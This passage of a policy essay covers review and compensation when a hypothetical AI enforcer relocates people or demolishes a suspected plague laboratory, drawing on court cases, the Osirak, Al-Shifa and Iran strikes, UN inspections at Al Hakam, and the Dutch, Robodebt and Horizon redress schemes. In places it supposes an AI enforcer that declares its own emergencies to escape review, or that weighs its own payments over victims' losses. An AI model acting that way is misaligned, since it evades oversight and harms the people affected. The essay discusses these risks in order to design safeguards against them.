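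If only 59 percent get home, the average loss is 0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 100, or about 47 units. The expected harm from refusing the stay rises to about 9.4, and the reviewer should stop the move. On these figures, refusing is right only if more than about 89 percent of wrongly moved people return. An enforcer that opposes a stay because it can bring people back should have to show how many it has brought back before and how long they waited, whereas the Supreme Court in *Nken* had only a sentence in a brief.

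An AI enforcer could overcome some of these obstacles better than a government can. It could record every resident and house before the move, keep everyone's papers in order, and take people home as quickly as it had removed them. Desire's return took about a week once officials wanted it, so much of the delay in such cases may come from unwillingness, which designers could try to prevent. They would have to make the enforcer obey a return order as promptly as a removal order, and fund the return journeys before removing anyone.

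The community where the residents now live might also refuse to let some of them leave, or the only road home might cross land whose owners object. The enforcer could return the residents by force, but it might then break the common rules it exists to uphold. It would do better to get the consent of the communities involved before moving anyone, and to leave the residents where they are if it can't.

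Bringing people back would not restore the time they lost. A child who leaves the settlement at six and wins the right to return at twelve will have gone to school somewhere else, and may have to leave friends there to go home. If the appeal lasts fifty years, most of the people with a right to return will never have lived in the settlement.

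## Demolishing a facility before any hearing

The enforcer can leave the settlement's residents at home until a reviewer rules, since nobody is in danger in the meantime. A laboratory that may release a plague tonight is a harder case. Many legal systems let officials act before any hearing in an emergency, even when the act is irreversible, and an AI enforcer would probably claim the same exception.

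In the classic American case, Chicago health inspectors told a cold storage company in October 1906 that 47 barrels of poultry in its warehouse had gone bad, and demanded them for destruction. A city ordinance required inspectors to destroy rotten food as soon as they found it. The company insisted that the poultry was wholesome and refused to hand it over, so the inspectors stopped all business at the warehouse. The company argued in federal court that the Constitution gave the owner a right to a hearing before the city destroyed anything.

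In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld, with one dissent, an ordinance that let the city destroy food without a prior hearing if inspectors found it unfit to eat. The Court reasoned that the inspectors' finding did not bind the owner, who could sue for damages afterward. The people who had destroyed the food would then have to prove to a jury that it was unfit. The Court relied on earlier cases, including one in which a Massachusetts health board had a horse killed because it believed the animal had glanders, a contagious disease. The Massachusetts court accepted that officials could not hold a jury trial before killing an infectious animal, but it let the owner sue the people who had killed the horse and argue that it had been healthy.

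The company reasonably replied that poultry in cold storage would keep for three months, long enough for a hearing. The justices answered that someone would have to guard the barrels in the meantime, which would cost money and might not work. They left it to lawmakers to decide when food was dangerous enough to destroy before a hearing. The company also pointed out that destroying the poultry would destroy the only proof that it was fit to eat. The justices did not discuss this, but their rule that the inspectors must prove the food was bad partly deals with it, because the inspectors lose if nobody can tell any longer what was in the barrels.

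### Three conditions for acting first

The reasoning in the poultry case can justify an irreversible act before a hearing if three conditions hold:

1. The danger is real, and it would arrive before a reviewer could make even a provisional ruling.
2. No reversible measure would contain the danger about as well.
3. A later hearing can still establish whether the enforcer was right and make it pay if it was wrong.

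The 47 barrels arguably failed the second condition, because the city could have locked the cold room. The justices' worry about guards made some sense in 1906, when guarding a room meant paying a man to stand outside it. An AI enforcer could watch a locked door for months at almost no cost.

Urgency depends on how quickly a reviewer can act. If the laboratory's owners can reach a judge within an hour, as in the earlier example of quick rulings on suspension, a danger two days away is not an emergency. The reviewer also has to check whether the danger is as urgent as claimed. The Supreme Court refused to do this in 1908, reasoning that elected lawmakers had already weighed the danger. An AI enforcer that decided alone what counted as an emergency would also be deciding when to exempt itself from review.

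The justices allowed the city to skip a hearing beforehand only because the owner would get one afterward, so the later hearing matters most to the argument. Governments that destroyed facilities in other countries have mostly not provided a later hearing.

### Osirak and Al-Shifa

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built nuclear reactor near Baghdad, before it was fueled. Israel said Iraq meant to use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs, and that attacking it once it was running would spread radioactive material over the city. Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had reported no violation.

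Twelve days later the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in *Resolution 487* (1981). It considered Iraq "entitled to appropriate redress" and noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility. The Council did not set an amount or appoint anyone to work one out. In 1986 the UN General Assembly reaffirmed in *Resolution 41/12* that Iraq was entitled to compensation.

Iraq seems never to have received any compensation. In January 2010 its prime minister was asking the United Nations whether Iraq could still claim it, according to the Jewish Journal's *Iraq to sue over ‘81 Osirak reactor attack* (2010). Daily Alert's *Iraq to Seek Compensation from Israel for '81 Airstrike on Osirak Reactor* (2019) reported that Iraq's parliament was considering a bill to demand the money. The Council's formal finding that Iraq had been wronged had some value, but nobody with power over Israel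 was willing to make Israel pay.

On 20 August 1998, the United States destroyed the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan with missiles before its owners had any hearing. Thirteen days earlier, Osama bin Laden's network had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing hundreds of people. President Bill Clinton said that the factory had links to bin Laden's network and was producing an essential ingredient of nerve gas.

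Much of the evidence for the nerve gas claim came from one soil sample, which an agent had collected near the factory months earlier. Tests found EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Outside chemists soon questioned whether a single sample was enough evidence, and whether the laboratory might have confused EMPTA with a similar compound. A chemist working for the factory's owner, Salah Idris, later tested samples from the site and found no EMPTA. Clinton and several of his advisers told the 9/11 Commission, the official American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, that they still thought they had been right. The commission reported in 2004 that no independent evidence had emerged to support their view.

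Idris said the factory had nothing to do with weapons or terrorism and had made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan. He spent over a decade trying to get a hearing. The CIA refused to compensate him. He sued for $50 million in a court that hears claims against the government, and lost. A bill in Congress to compensate the victims died in committee. In a separate lawsuit, a judge held that the government was immune from all of his claims. By the time the full appeals court in Washington heard that case, he had stopped asking for money and wanted only a retraction of the accusations and a declaration that the United States had broken international law by refusing to compensate him.

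In *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), the D.C. Circuit refused to hear the claims. The judges said courts have no standards for judging whether a military strike was justified, and that the Constitution leaves such decisions to the President and Congress. They assumed Idris's allegations were true to decide whether the case could go ahead, so no court ever tested the evidence on either side. They also stressed that they were not calling the strike justified.

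Their argument has some force, because a judge would have had to examine secret intelligence and guess what the President would have done with better information. But the judges accepted that courts review the detention of alleged enemies and the seizure of alleged enemy property, so Idris could have had a hearing if the government had seized his factory instead of destroying it. The government had also frozen about $24 million of his money, which it released in May 1999 after he sued. He recovered the money but nothing for the factory, although the same accusation lay behind both measures.

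The court that rejected Idris's $50 million claim held that owners get no compensation when the military destroys property that the President has designated as enemy war-making property. Idris argued that the designation was wrong, but under that rule the designation itself prevented him from challenging it. An AI enforcer's founders could easily make the same mistake by promising compensation to "innocent" owners and letting the enforcer decide who was innocent.

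The secrecy problem would be easier to solve with an AI enforcer, because the communities that set it up could give the reviewer access to everything the enforcer knew. They would have to write this access into the rules at the start. If the enforcer could withhold its evidence for security reasons, the laboratory's owners would be in Idris's position.

### Five years at Al Hakam

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council required it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and the facilities that made them, and created a Special Commission to supervise their destruction. The Commission therefore had its authority before it made an accusation about any particular building, unlike the governments that ordered the raids on Osirak and Al-Shifa.

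Iraq described Al Hakam, an isolated complex in the desert south-west of Baghdad, as a civilian plant for vaccines and animal feed. When inspectors first visited in September 1991, they noticed the air defences, the bunker-like buildings and the weak business case for making animal feed there, but found no proof of weapons work. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the activities of the Special Commission* (1996), the Commission put its case together only in late 1994, when it tried to account for all the equipment and growth media, the nutrients in which bacteria multiply, that Iraq had bought. It followed up with inspections and interviews with more than 50 Iraqis.

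In February 1995 the Commission presented Iraq with its conclusions. Iraq denied everything until July, when it admitted that it had produced biological warfare agents at Al Hakam. It denied putting any of them into weapons until August. The Commission took almost another year to work out which items to destroy. In May and June 1996, Iraqi workers supervised by the Commission blew up every building and embedded damaged equipment in concrete so that nobody could repair it.

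The Commission sometimes acted before Iraq confessed. In July 1995 it finished destroying or disabling missile production equipment despite Iraq's strong protests that the equipment had no forbidden use. In November, Iraq conceded that it had bought the equipment for forbidden missiles. The Commission had investigated for about two years before it acted, and the protests gave it no new reason to doubt its findings.

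The Commission also destroyed selectively. A vaccine plant at Al Dawrah had made botulinum toxin in 1990, but it was built to make foot-and-mouth vaccine for livestock. *The destruction, removal or rendering harmless of proscribed items and materials* (2003), a history by UNMOVIC, the inspection body that replaced the Commission, reports that the Commission destroyed about 40 pieces of equipment there and disabled the air-handling system, but left the buildings standing and monitored them. The Commission also let Iraq keep three industrial chillers from Al Hakam for hospitals, but Iraq moved one of them to a factory instead, so the inspectors had to put a camera on it.

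Al Hakam is an imperfect model for an AI enforcer. Iraq had just lost a war and had to accept the inspectors, and the Commission judged its own cases without court review. Waiting was also less dangerous than it would be with a laboratory about to release a plague. UNMOVIC's history describes Al Hakam as a civilian complex between 1991 and 1995, producing or trying to produce yeast for animal feed and making a bacterial insecticide. But the plant expanded in those years, so if the inspectors had left before they built their case, Iraq would have kept a working weapons factory.

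### When the proof goes with the building

The strike made it harder for either side to prove its case. Idris's chemist had to look for proof of innocence in the factory's ruins. Finding no EMPTA there was weak evidence, because a sceptic could say that the explosion, the fire or the rain had removed it.

In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed its own stock of VX along with the records, partly to hide how much it had made. It later said nothing was left, but it could not prove this. UNMOVIC's *Examples of lessons learned* (2005) explains that the destruction removed physical evidence essential for checking Iraq's account. The question was still open in March 2003, when the United States and its allies invaded. They found no stockpiles. An accused party that destroys something forbidden without witnesses may therefore look as guilty as one that kept it.

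Samples can mislead too. In 1991 inspectors took several samples from equipment at Al Hakam, and one laboratory found no biological agents in them. Iraq had cleaned the site before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors also judged the plant by the safety standards of richer countries, so they assumed it was too poorly contained to make dangerous bacteria. UNMOVIC warns that negative samples can lead to wrong conclusions and that the inspected side may exploit such results.

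A dispute over missile warheads shows why one laboratory is not enough. In 1998 a national laboratory found traces of VX breakdown products on warhead fragments, and Iraq disputed the finding. Three laboratories then tested other fragments. All three found a decontamination compound, but only one found a possible breakdown product of a nerve agent, and that agent was not necessarily VX. UNMOVIC afterwards required at least two outside laboratories to analyse each sample independently, with a record of everyone who had handled it. It gave one portion to Iraq and kept another for reference. It also recommended keeping samples until better tests existed. A laboratory that found anthrax spores in samples from a dump at Al Hakam in 1996 could still examine their genetics some years later.

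An enforcer that had to demolish the laboratory could follow the same procedure. The staff say they are working on a harmless relative of the banned pathogen, and genetic sequencing could show whether that is true. Some chemicals kill a microbe but leave its genetic material readable, so the enforcer could make the samples safe and still keep the evidence. It should give one set of samples to the staff, one to the reviewer and one to an independent store. It should also copy all the notebooks, shipping papers and computer files, because it does not know which of them matter. In the earlier example, the case depended on a delivery note for a mislabelled shipment. Filming the building room by room would help the reviewer value it later, although the staff would need some assurance that the enforcer had not altered the film.

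If the enforcer had time to do this and did not, the reviewer should presume that the laboratory was innocent. Otherwise an enforcer with a weak case would do better in the appeal by destroying more. The presumption would sometimes favour a guilty laboratory, but its owners would at most receive money they did not deserve, and they could not continue their work on the plague.

### The strikes on Iran

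The attacks on Iran in June 2025 show how force can reduce what outsiders know. On 12 June the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its duty to account for its nuclear material. Israel began bombing nuclear and military sites the next day, and on 22 June the United States bombed nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The IAEA estimated that at the start of the war Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to the level used in weapons.

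Iran then restricted inspections, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it could no longer verify where this uranium was or how much remained. Iran shares the blame for this, but the agency had been able to measure the stockpile before the strikes. Anyone arguing that Iran had or had not been hiding material now had much less evidence.

Estimates of the damage varied widely at first. President Trump said the sites had been "obliterated". An early assessment by American military intelligence, leaked within days, put the setback at a few months, while the CIA director said Iran would need years to rebuild key facilities. In July the Pentagon estimated a delay of one to two years. These estimates measure different things, since a country can lose most of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and still have the enriched uranium and the people who know how to use it.

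The legal dispute is about how urgent the threat was. The UN Charter allows a state to use force without the Security Council's permission only in self-defence, and many international lawyers accept force before an attack only if the attack is imminent. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and the IAEA's director said in June that he had no proof of a systematic effort to build one. Many lawyers therefore concluded that the strikes were unlawful. Defenders replied that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, having exchanged missile attacks in 2024, and that a state need not wait until its enemy has assembled a bomb. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel. No court is likely to rule on the question, because neither Israel nor the United States accepts the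 general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The United States can also veto any Council resolution.

Iran's breach of its accounting duties was on record, so the dispute is about whether the breach justified bombing. An AI enforcer could likewise be right that a laboratory had broken a rule and still be wrong to demolish it immediately, because a violation does not establish an emergency.

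### Time to finish

Critics of a strict rule object that it gives violators time to finish what they are doing. Iraq scrubbed its weapons sites between June and August 1991, before the first biological weapons inspectors arrived. A laboratory that knew the enforcer could not act against it for 30 days might move its cultures elsewhere or release them.

This is a good argument for reaching the building quickly. If inspectors had sealed Al Hakam in June 1991, Iraq could not have cleaned it, and the Commission might have saved years of investigation. Demolishing it in June would have removed evidence, just as the cleaning did. An AI enforcer that could lock a building within minutes of its finding would remove much of the violators' advantage without destroying anything.

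Sometimes an enforcer will lose its chance to act before the harm is close. Israel could have waited a few months at Osirak without facing an Iraqi bomb, but by then the reactor might have held fuel and become too dangerous to attack. This is a fair reason to act early, but it should count for less if the enforcer let the time for review pass. If an enforcer watched the laboratory for six weeks and then announced that it had to act tonight, it should have to explain why it had not asked a reviewer in the first week.

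A rule with no emergency exception would have a worse problem, because it could protect a group that wanted to release a pathogen better than it protected honest laboratories. Such a group could build a laboratory that was dangerous to seal, for instance one that vented its cultures when the power failed.

### The laboratory tonight

The conditions rule out immediately demolishing the original laboratory. Sealing it cuts the expected harm of waiting to a few units, so there is no emergency that would justify demolition, however strong the evidence of guilt.

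Suppose instead that the enforcer learns that someone inside intends to release the cultures through the ventilation at midnight, and that no seal would hold them. The enforcer would have to act before then, but it still wouldn't need to destroy the building if it could destroy the cultures with heat or disinfectant. Blowing up a laboratory might even spread what was in it. The UN inspectors at Al Dawrah stopped a similar danger by destroying some equipment and disabling the air system. If the enforcer destroyed only the cultures, innocent staff would lose years of work, but they would keep their instruments, their notes and a place to start again.

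If nothing short of full demolition will work, the enforcer must decide whether it has time to take samples and wait for the results. Suppose the tests take a day, would clear half of the innocent laboratories and would never clear a guilty one. With the earlier figures, a 0.2 chance of innocence and a loss of 100 units from demolishing an innocent laboratory, waiting prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10 units. The expected harm from waiting is 0.8 × 40 = 32 units times the chance that a guilty laboratory does all its harm on that day. Waiting is therefore better if that chance is below about 31 percent. If a guilty laboratory would do 4,000 units of harm instead of 40, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent, and waiting would hardly ever be justified.

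The tests would also have to be very accurate. Permanently releasing a guilty laboratory causes 500 units of harm, so waiting has no benefit if the tests wrongly clear more than 2.5 percent of guilty laboratories, even if none of them does any harm during the day of waiting. Given the negative samples from Al Hakam, we can't assume the tests would be that accurate at a site whose owners had time to clean it.

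Taking samples before demolition might take ten minutes, much less time than waiting for the results. It would not save the building, but it would give the staff evidence for an appeal. Only a danger that could arrive within those ten minutes would excuse an enforcer from taking samples.

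## Paying for what cannot be restored

If the staff use those samples to win their appeal, the reviewer still cannot give them back the building, so most of what they receive will be money. How well money substitutes for a reversal depends on what they lost, who has to pay and how long they wait.

### The order of remedies

The basic principle comes from a dispute over a nitrate plant that Germany built during the First World War at Chorzów, in a part of Upper Silesia that later became Polish. In July 1922 Poland seized the plant, which one German company owned and another ran. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, held that the seizure broke a treaty that, with narrow exceptions, barred Poland from taking such property even if it paid. By 1928 both countries accepted that returning the plant was not feasible, so the Court had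 to decide what Poland owed instead.

In its 1928 judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces, the Court reasoned that reparation should, as far as possible, remove "all the consequences of the illegal act" and put the victims in the position they would probably have been in without it. The wrongdoer should return what it took or, if that is impossible, pay what the return would be worth. It should also pay damages for any remaining loss.

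Poland could not compensate the companies by paying only the plant's value on the day of the seizure plus interest. That would be a fair price for a lawful purchase by the state, and if an unlawful seizure cost no more, the treaty's prohibition would have made no financial difference. The Court therefore asked experts what the plant had been worth in 1922, what profit or loss it would have made since, and what it would be worth in 1928 if the companies had kept it and developed it like a similar plant they ran at Piesteritz. The parties settled in November 1928 (Permanent Court of International Justice, 1929), so the experts never had to answer and no court put a figure on the loss.

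The same method would suit the laboratory. A payment covering only the value of the building and its contents on the day of the demolition would leave out whatever the staff would have achieved by the time of the ruling. A reviewer could estimate that from a comparable laboratory that nobody demolished. The estimate might also help the enforcer, since it could show that the research would have achieved nothing.

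Under the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state must first restore what it took or destroyed, unless this is materially impossible or the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit of restoring instead of paying. It must then pay for financial losses that restoration does not cover, including lost profits. For any remaining harm, it owes *satisfaction*, such as an admission of the breach or a formal apology.

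An enforcer bound by this order could not choose to pay merely because it was cheaper than rebuilding. If it could rebuild easily, it could seldom claim that rebuilding was a disproportionate burden, so the owners of a demolished laboratory would usually be entitled to a new one. Satisfaction would still matter to them, as it did to Salah Idris, who by the end of his lawsuit over the factory in Sudan wanted satisfaction instead of money.

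In *A compensação como reparação moral e como justificação moral dos riscos*, Hayenhjelm separates compensation that expresses regret from compensation that only makes up for a loss. She reports that on the dominant view, compensation cannot fully repair a moral wrong without an apology or a punishment. If an AI enforcer paid owners automatically within seconds of a ruling, the payment would make up for a loss without expressing regret. The people responsible for the enforcer would have to admit the wrong themselves.

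### Whether an enforcer may buy the right to demolish

A duty to pay victims in full may seem to be all the restraint an enforcer needs. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) gives the standard account of how this would work. Under a *property rule*, anyone who wants what you own must buy it at a price you accept. Under a *liability rule*, someone may take or destroy it without your consent if they pay a value set by an outsider, such as a court. The same house can have both kinds of protection. A neighbour who wants it has to persuade the owner to sell, but a government that wants it for a road can take it and pay.

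Liability rules exist because bargaining often fails. "Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability" gives the example of a town whose 100,000 people would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in all. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who each value their plot at $8,000, for a total of $8 million. Everyone could gain from a sale, but if enough owners hold out for a bigger share of the difference, there will be no park. Officials can solve this by setting the price, but it may be too low for an owner who is attached to the land.

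An AI enforcer could not work under a strict property rule, because a guilty laboratory would never consent to its own demolition. A ruling by the reviewer can replace that consent, so the reversibility requirement still applies, whatever the enforcer offers to pay. A liability rule makes sense for real emergencies of the kind Chicago claimed over the poultry.

With only a liability rule, the enforcer could demolish any laboratory at any time for a price. Calabresi and Melamed ask why the law does not simply charge a thief the value of what he stole, and answer that this would turn every property rule into a liability rule. Outsiders can only estimate what a thing is worth to its owner, so a thief's willingness to pay the estimate does not show that he values it more than the owner does. The law therefore adds a penalty, which keeps people from treating a prohibition as a price. By the same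 reasoning, an enforcer that demolished a laboratory it could have sealed should owe more than the laboratory was worth, and one that demolished it in a real emergency should owe only its value.

They also describe an arrangement that lawyers had mostly overlooked, in which the neighbours of a polluting factory may stop the pollution but must compensate the factory. This might suit the growers if their plant really would spread. The growers broke a common rule, but they were open about their work and thought the plant was safe. If the communities whose harvests they endangered paid them for the lost investment, they would have less reason to hide a bag of seeds. The payment would have to exclude anyone who knew of the danger, or people might breed dangerous plants to be paid to give them up.

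### Two kinds of compensation

The philosopher Robert Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, distinguishes compensation that gives people other means to the same ends from compensation that offers them different ends. An artificial leg is the first kind, because it helps an amputee walk. A cruise for someone whose husband has died is the second kind, because it may bring pleasure but does not replace any part of the marriage.

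Many economists would see no difference between the two kinds of compensation as long as people end up as well off as before by their own judgment. Goodin thinks the first kind is morally better and argues that only it can make an otherwise impermissible policy permissible. If he is right, an enforcer could not justify destroying something irreplaceable by promising to pay for it, although another reason, such as stopping a plague, might still justify the act.

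In the laboratory example, demolishing an innocent laboratory does 100 units of harm. Suppose money can replace 60 of them and the other 40 are the lost cultures. If the enforcer pays 60 to every innocent laboratory and one demolished laboratory in five is innocent, the average payment per demolition is 0.2 × 60 = 12. The average loss is 0.2 × 100 = 20, which leaves an average of 8 units uncompensated. Innocent owners bear all of this shortfall, at 40 units each, because the other four owners in five lose nothing they were entitled to keep.

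The enforcer could pay another 40 units in money, but this would be Goodin's second kind of compensation. A scientist could use the money to retire early but not to finish the study.

The uncovered loss can also distort the enforcer's choices. Suppose the chance of guilt is 0.9 and the reviewer never errs. The expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 from demolishing at once and 3 + 0.9 × 5 = 7.5 from sealing, so the enforcer should seal. But if it counts only the compensation it would pay, demolition costs it 0.1 × 60 = 6 and looks cheaper than sealing. If only half of the innocent owners could prove their innocence afterwards, its expected payment would fall to 3. An enforcer that weighs its own payments instead of its victims' losses will demolish too often, especially where the losses are hardest to replace or to prove.

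The settlement is harder still to compensate. In *The Irreplaceability of Place*, Madock (2021) argues that the homelands people in small island states may lose are irreplaceable because of their historical, personal and sacred value, and that both of Goodin's kinds of compensation fail for such a loss. The second kind may even add to the harm, since residents who are offered city flats and a cash sum for their village may conclude that nobody understood what they lost. They should still be paid, because displaced people need somewhere to live, and the money that Britain paid the Chagos Islanders relieved poverty. But probably no sum will close the case.

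### When the police destroy a house

In these calculations, the enforcer pays whenever it is wrong about the owner, but American courts often refuse to make police pay for destroying the property of people who were never suspects.

In June 2015 an armed man suspected of shoplifting ran from the police in Greenwood Village, Colorado, and broke into a stranger's house. During a 19-hour siege, officers fired gas into the house, set off explosives and broke through the walls with an armoured vehicle. The owner, Leo Lech, had to tear down what was left and spent nearly $400,000 rebuilding. The city offered him about $5,000. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use, but in *Lech v. Jackson* (2019) a federal appeal court held that this duty did not apply because the officers were enforcing criminal law, not acquiring property for public use.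 The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

In July 2020, a fugitive who had kidnapped a 15-year-old girl hid with her in Vicki Baker's house in McKinney, Texas, which was empty and about to be sold. He let the girl go but refused to come out, and the police used gas, explosives and an armoured vehicle before finding that he had killed himself. Neither Baker's insurer nor the city would pay for the damage the police caused. A jury awarded her $59,656.59, but in *Baker v. City of McKinney* (2023) a federal appeal court overturned the award. It reasoned from older cases that a government owes nothing for property its officers had to damage in an emergency to prevent imminent harm to people. When the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the question was important and still open. In 2025 the trial judge awarded Baker the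 same sum under the Texas constitution, which Texas courts read more generously than the federal one.

The appeal court's reasoning explains why the officers were allowed to damage the house, but not why Baker should bear the cost. The Supreme Court wrote in 1960 that the duty to pay exists to stop the government from making a few people carry burdens that in fairness belong to the public as a whole. Split among McKinney's nearly 200,000 residents, her award comes to about 30 cents each.

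Any compensation scheme would burden cities with examining claims from suspects' relatives and friends, some of whom had helped the suspects hide. Officers who knew that every broken door would cost their city money might also hesitate when they should act. This second objection is weaker, because officers rarely pay. The law professor Joanna Schwartz studied lawsuits over police misconduct in some of the largest American police departments and found that officers personally paid about 0.02 percent of the money that went to plaintiffs.

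In *Compensation and Redistribution*, Goodin suggests why the law stops where it does. People often go uncompensated for losses that money could easily replace, and he thinks this is because nobody can work out who ought to pay. Wrongdoers were the first to pay because it was obvious that they should. Schemes that pay injured workers regardless of fault came later, once insurance let everyone in a risky business share the cost. Similarly, the communities that adopt the common rules all benefit from enforcement, so it is reasonable for them all to help pay for its mistakes.

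A rule that the enforcer pays only when it was careless would leave most innocent owners with nothing. The 20 innocent laboratories in the example all faced evidence that made guilt four times as likely as innocence, and acting on such evidence is not necessarily careless. The reviewer would also have to judge whether an AI's reasoning met some standard of care, which Rost thinks people could no longer do. If payment is automatic whenever the owner turns out to be innocent, the reviewer only has to decide what was in the freezer. Fault could still determine whether the enforcer owed the extra penalty.

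### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Three governments have had to compensate large numbers of people after enforcement that relied on automated systems. In each case, officials had wrongly taken mainly money, which ought to be the easiest thing to give back. None of these systems was an AI enforcer, and people made the worst decisions, but the cases show what happens when an error affects thousands of households before anyone corrects it.

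In the 2000s and 2010s the Dutch tax authority accused thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefit. It often demanded a full year's benefit back because of a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 a computer program helped choose which applications officials should examine. The program counted foreign nationality as a sign of risk, and officials could not see why it had picked a particular family. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

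About 69,000 people applied for redress, and officials recognised more than 43,000 of them as victims, according to the Dutch government's progress report *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). The parents received a little over €40,000 on average, and the government cancelled their public debts. *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) shows that everyone recognised as a victim gets at least €30,000, but that about 7,400 were contesting their assessments in February 2026.

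These sums do not cover all the harm the debts caused. Some parents lost a home or a job. By March 2026 about 19,000 parents had claimed for further damage and 3,300 had received some compensation. The separate committee on actual damage had a queue of about 9,000 parents, which would have taken 15 years to clear. The government asked the parents in that queue to choose one of two quicker routes, which offer standard amounts. Parents with unusual losses can then still ask for an individual calculation, but this may produce a lower figure because it examines more closely what the debts caused.

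Goodin's test for a good scheme is that payment should be complete, swift and certain, so that people can carry on with the lives they had planned. The Dutch scheme shows how these aims conflict. Working out each family's losses is slow, and standard amounts don't cover the worst losses. Generous entry rules can also lead to payments to people who were not victims. A newspaper investigation, summarised in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026), found at least 20,000 such cases, which would come to €600 million if each person received the minimum. The newspaper relied on internal emails and seven sources close to the assessments. It also found that senior officials and politicians had ignored warnings, and that the extra cases delayed help for real victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht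 compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The government will not ask for the money back, which seems right after a scandal about wrongful demands for repayment.

Proving what the debts caused has taken even longer. In 2023 a court ruled that the state had acted unlawfully towards a family from Nijverdal who had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Three years later, an independent examination linked the parents' and children's psychiatric problems to the affair, Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) reported. Their lawyer said it was the first time anyone had established such a link in a civil case. The family is still fighting to be compensated for its actual losses.

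Children have a separate, weaker claim and receive between €2,000 and €10,000 depending on their age. In November 2026 a court in The Hague found the state liable to three children whose mother had faced demands for eight different years. According to Blik op Nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*, the court reasoned that the benefit rules protect only the parent who applies, but that the state also had a duty to consider the children's interests and could foresee that demands on this scale would ruin the whole family. The mother had received €197,092, all of which she says went on debts, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The court called the case exceptional, so other children cannot simply rely on it.

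The most serious claims concern children whom courts placed in foster homes or institutions. Statistics Netherlands counted roughly 2,000 such children in affected families. It found no sign that the scandal had made placements more common on average, since many of these families already had other problems. The average doesn't show whether the scandal led to a particular placement, and only a review of the family's file might. The government had promised to review all of these files, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that the review will not go ahead for now. Two sisters, aged 12 and 13, recently returned to their parents from a foster home. The children who are still away will soon be adults, and a ruling after that would come too late for them to grow up at home.

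### Robodebt and Horizon

The Australian government repaid people faster because it knew exactly what it had taken. Between 2015 and 2019 it ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid welfare. It took a person's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then correctly claimed benefits while unemployed would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight, and the government would bill them for the supposed overpayment. They then had to find old payslips to prove the debt wrong.

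The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. After conceding in court in November 2019 that averaging could not prove a debt, it announced refunds within months and cancelled the remaining debts. Compensation for the harm took much longer. A court-approved settlement in 2021 provided A$112 million, less than A$300 a person. In 2023 a public inquiry showed that officials had known of legal doubts from the start, and it heard from mothers whose sons had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. In September 2025, ten years after the scheme began, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

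From 1999 the British Post Office required its branch managers to use Horizon, an accounting system built by Fujitsu. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing, and the managers had to make up the shortfalls themselves, many from their savings. More than 900 were convicted of crimes such as theft and false accounting, most of them prosecuted by the Post Office, and some went to prison. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence.

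In 2019 a group of 555 claimants won a £57.75 million settlement, but after legal costs they received only about £12 million, or roughly £21,600 each. Parliament cancelled most of the convictions in May 2024. People whose convictions were overturned can now accept a fixed £600,000 or ask for an individual assessment, and many others can accept £75,000. By the end of 2025 more than 9,000 people had received over £1.2 billion in total. In July 2025 the public inquiry reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and some claimants had died of other causes before they were paid.

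The refunds in Australia were quick because the government had a record of every debt, and an AI enforcer could easily keep such a record of everything it seized or destroyed. It could also pay the undisputed part on the day of the ruling. But the record of debts could not show which illnesses, divorces or deaths the debts had caused, and those claims took a decade or more. The owners of the laboratory might be paid the price of their instruments within a minute and still be arguing ten years later about what the lost study would have found.

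### Money set aside in advance

An owner can be more certain of payment if the money is set aside before the enforcer acts. Under a 1931 statute, the US federal government can take ownership of land at once by depositing its estimate of the price with a court. The owner can draw on the deposit immediately and argue for more afterwards. An AI enforcer could similarly be barred from demolishing the laboratory until 60 units were in an account that only the reviewer controlled.

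Separate deposits for 100 demolitions would tie up 6,000 units, although the enforcer would pay out only 20 × 60 = 1,200 on average. A shared fund would tie up less. If the cases are independent, 28 or fewer of the 100 laboratories will be innocent about 98 percent of the time, so a fund of 28 × 60 = 1,680 units would nearly always be enough.

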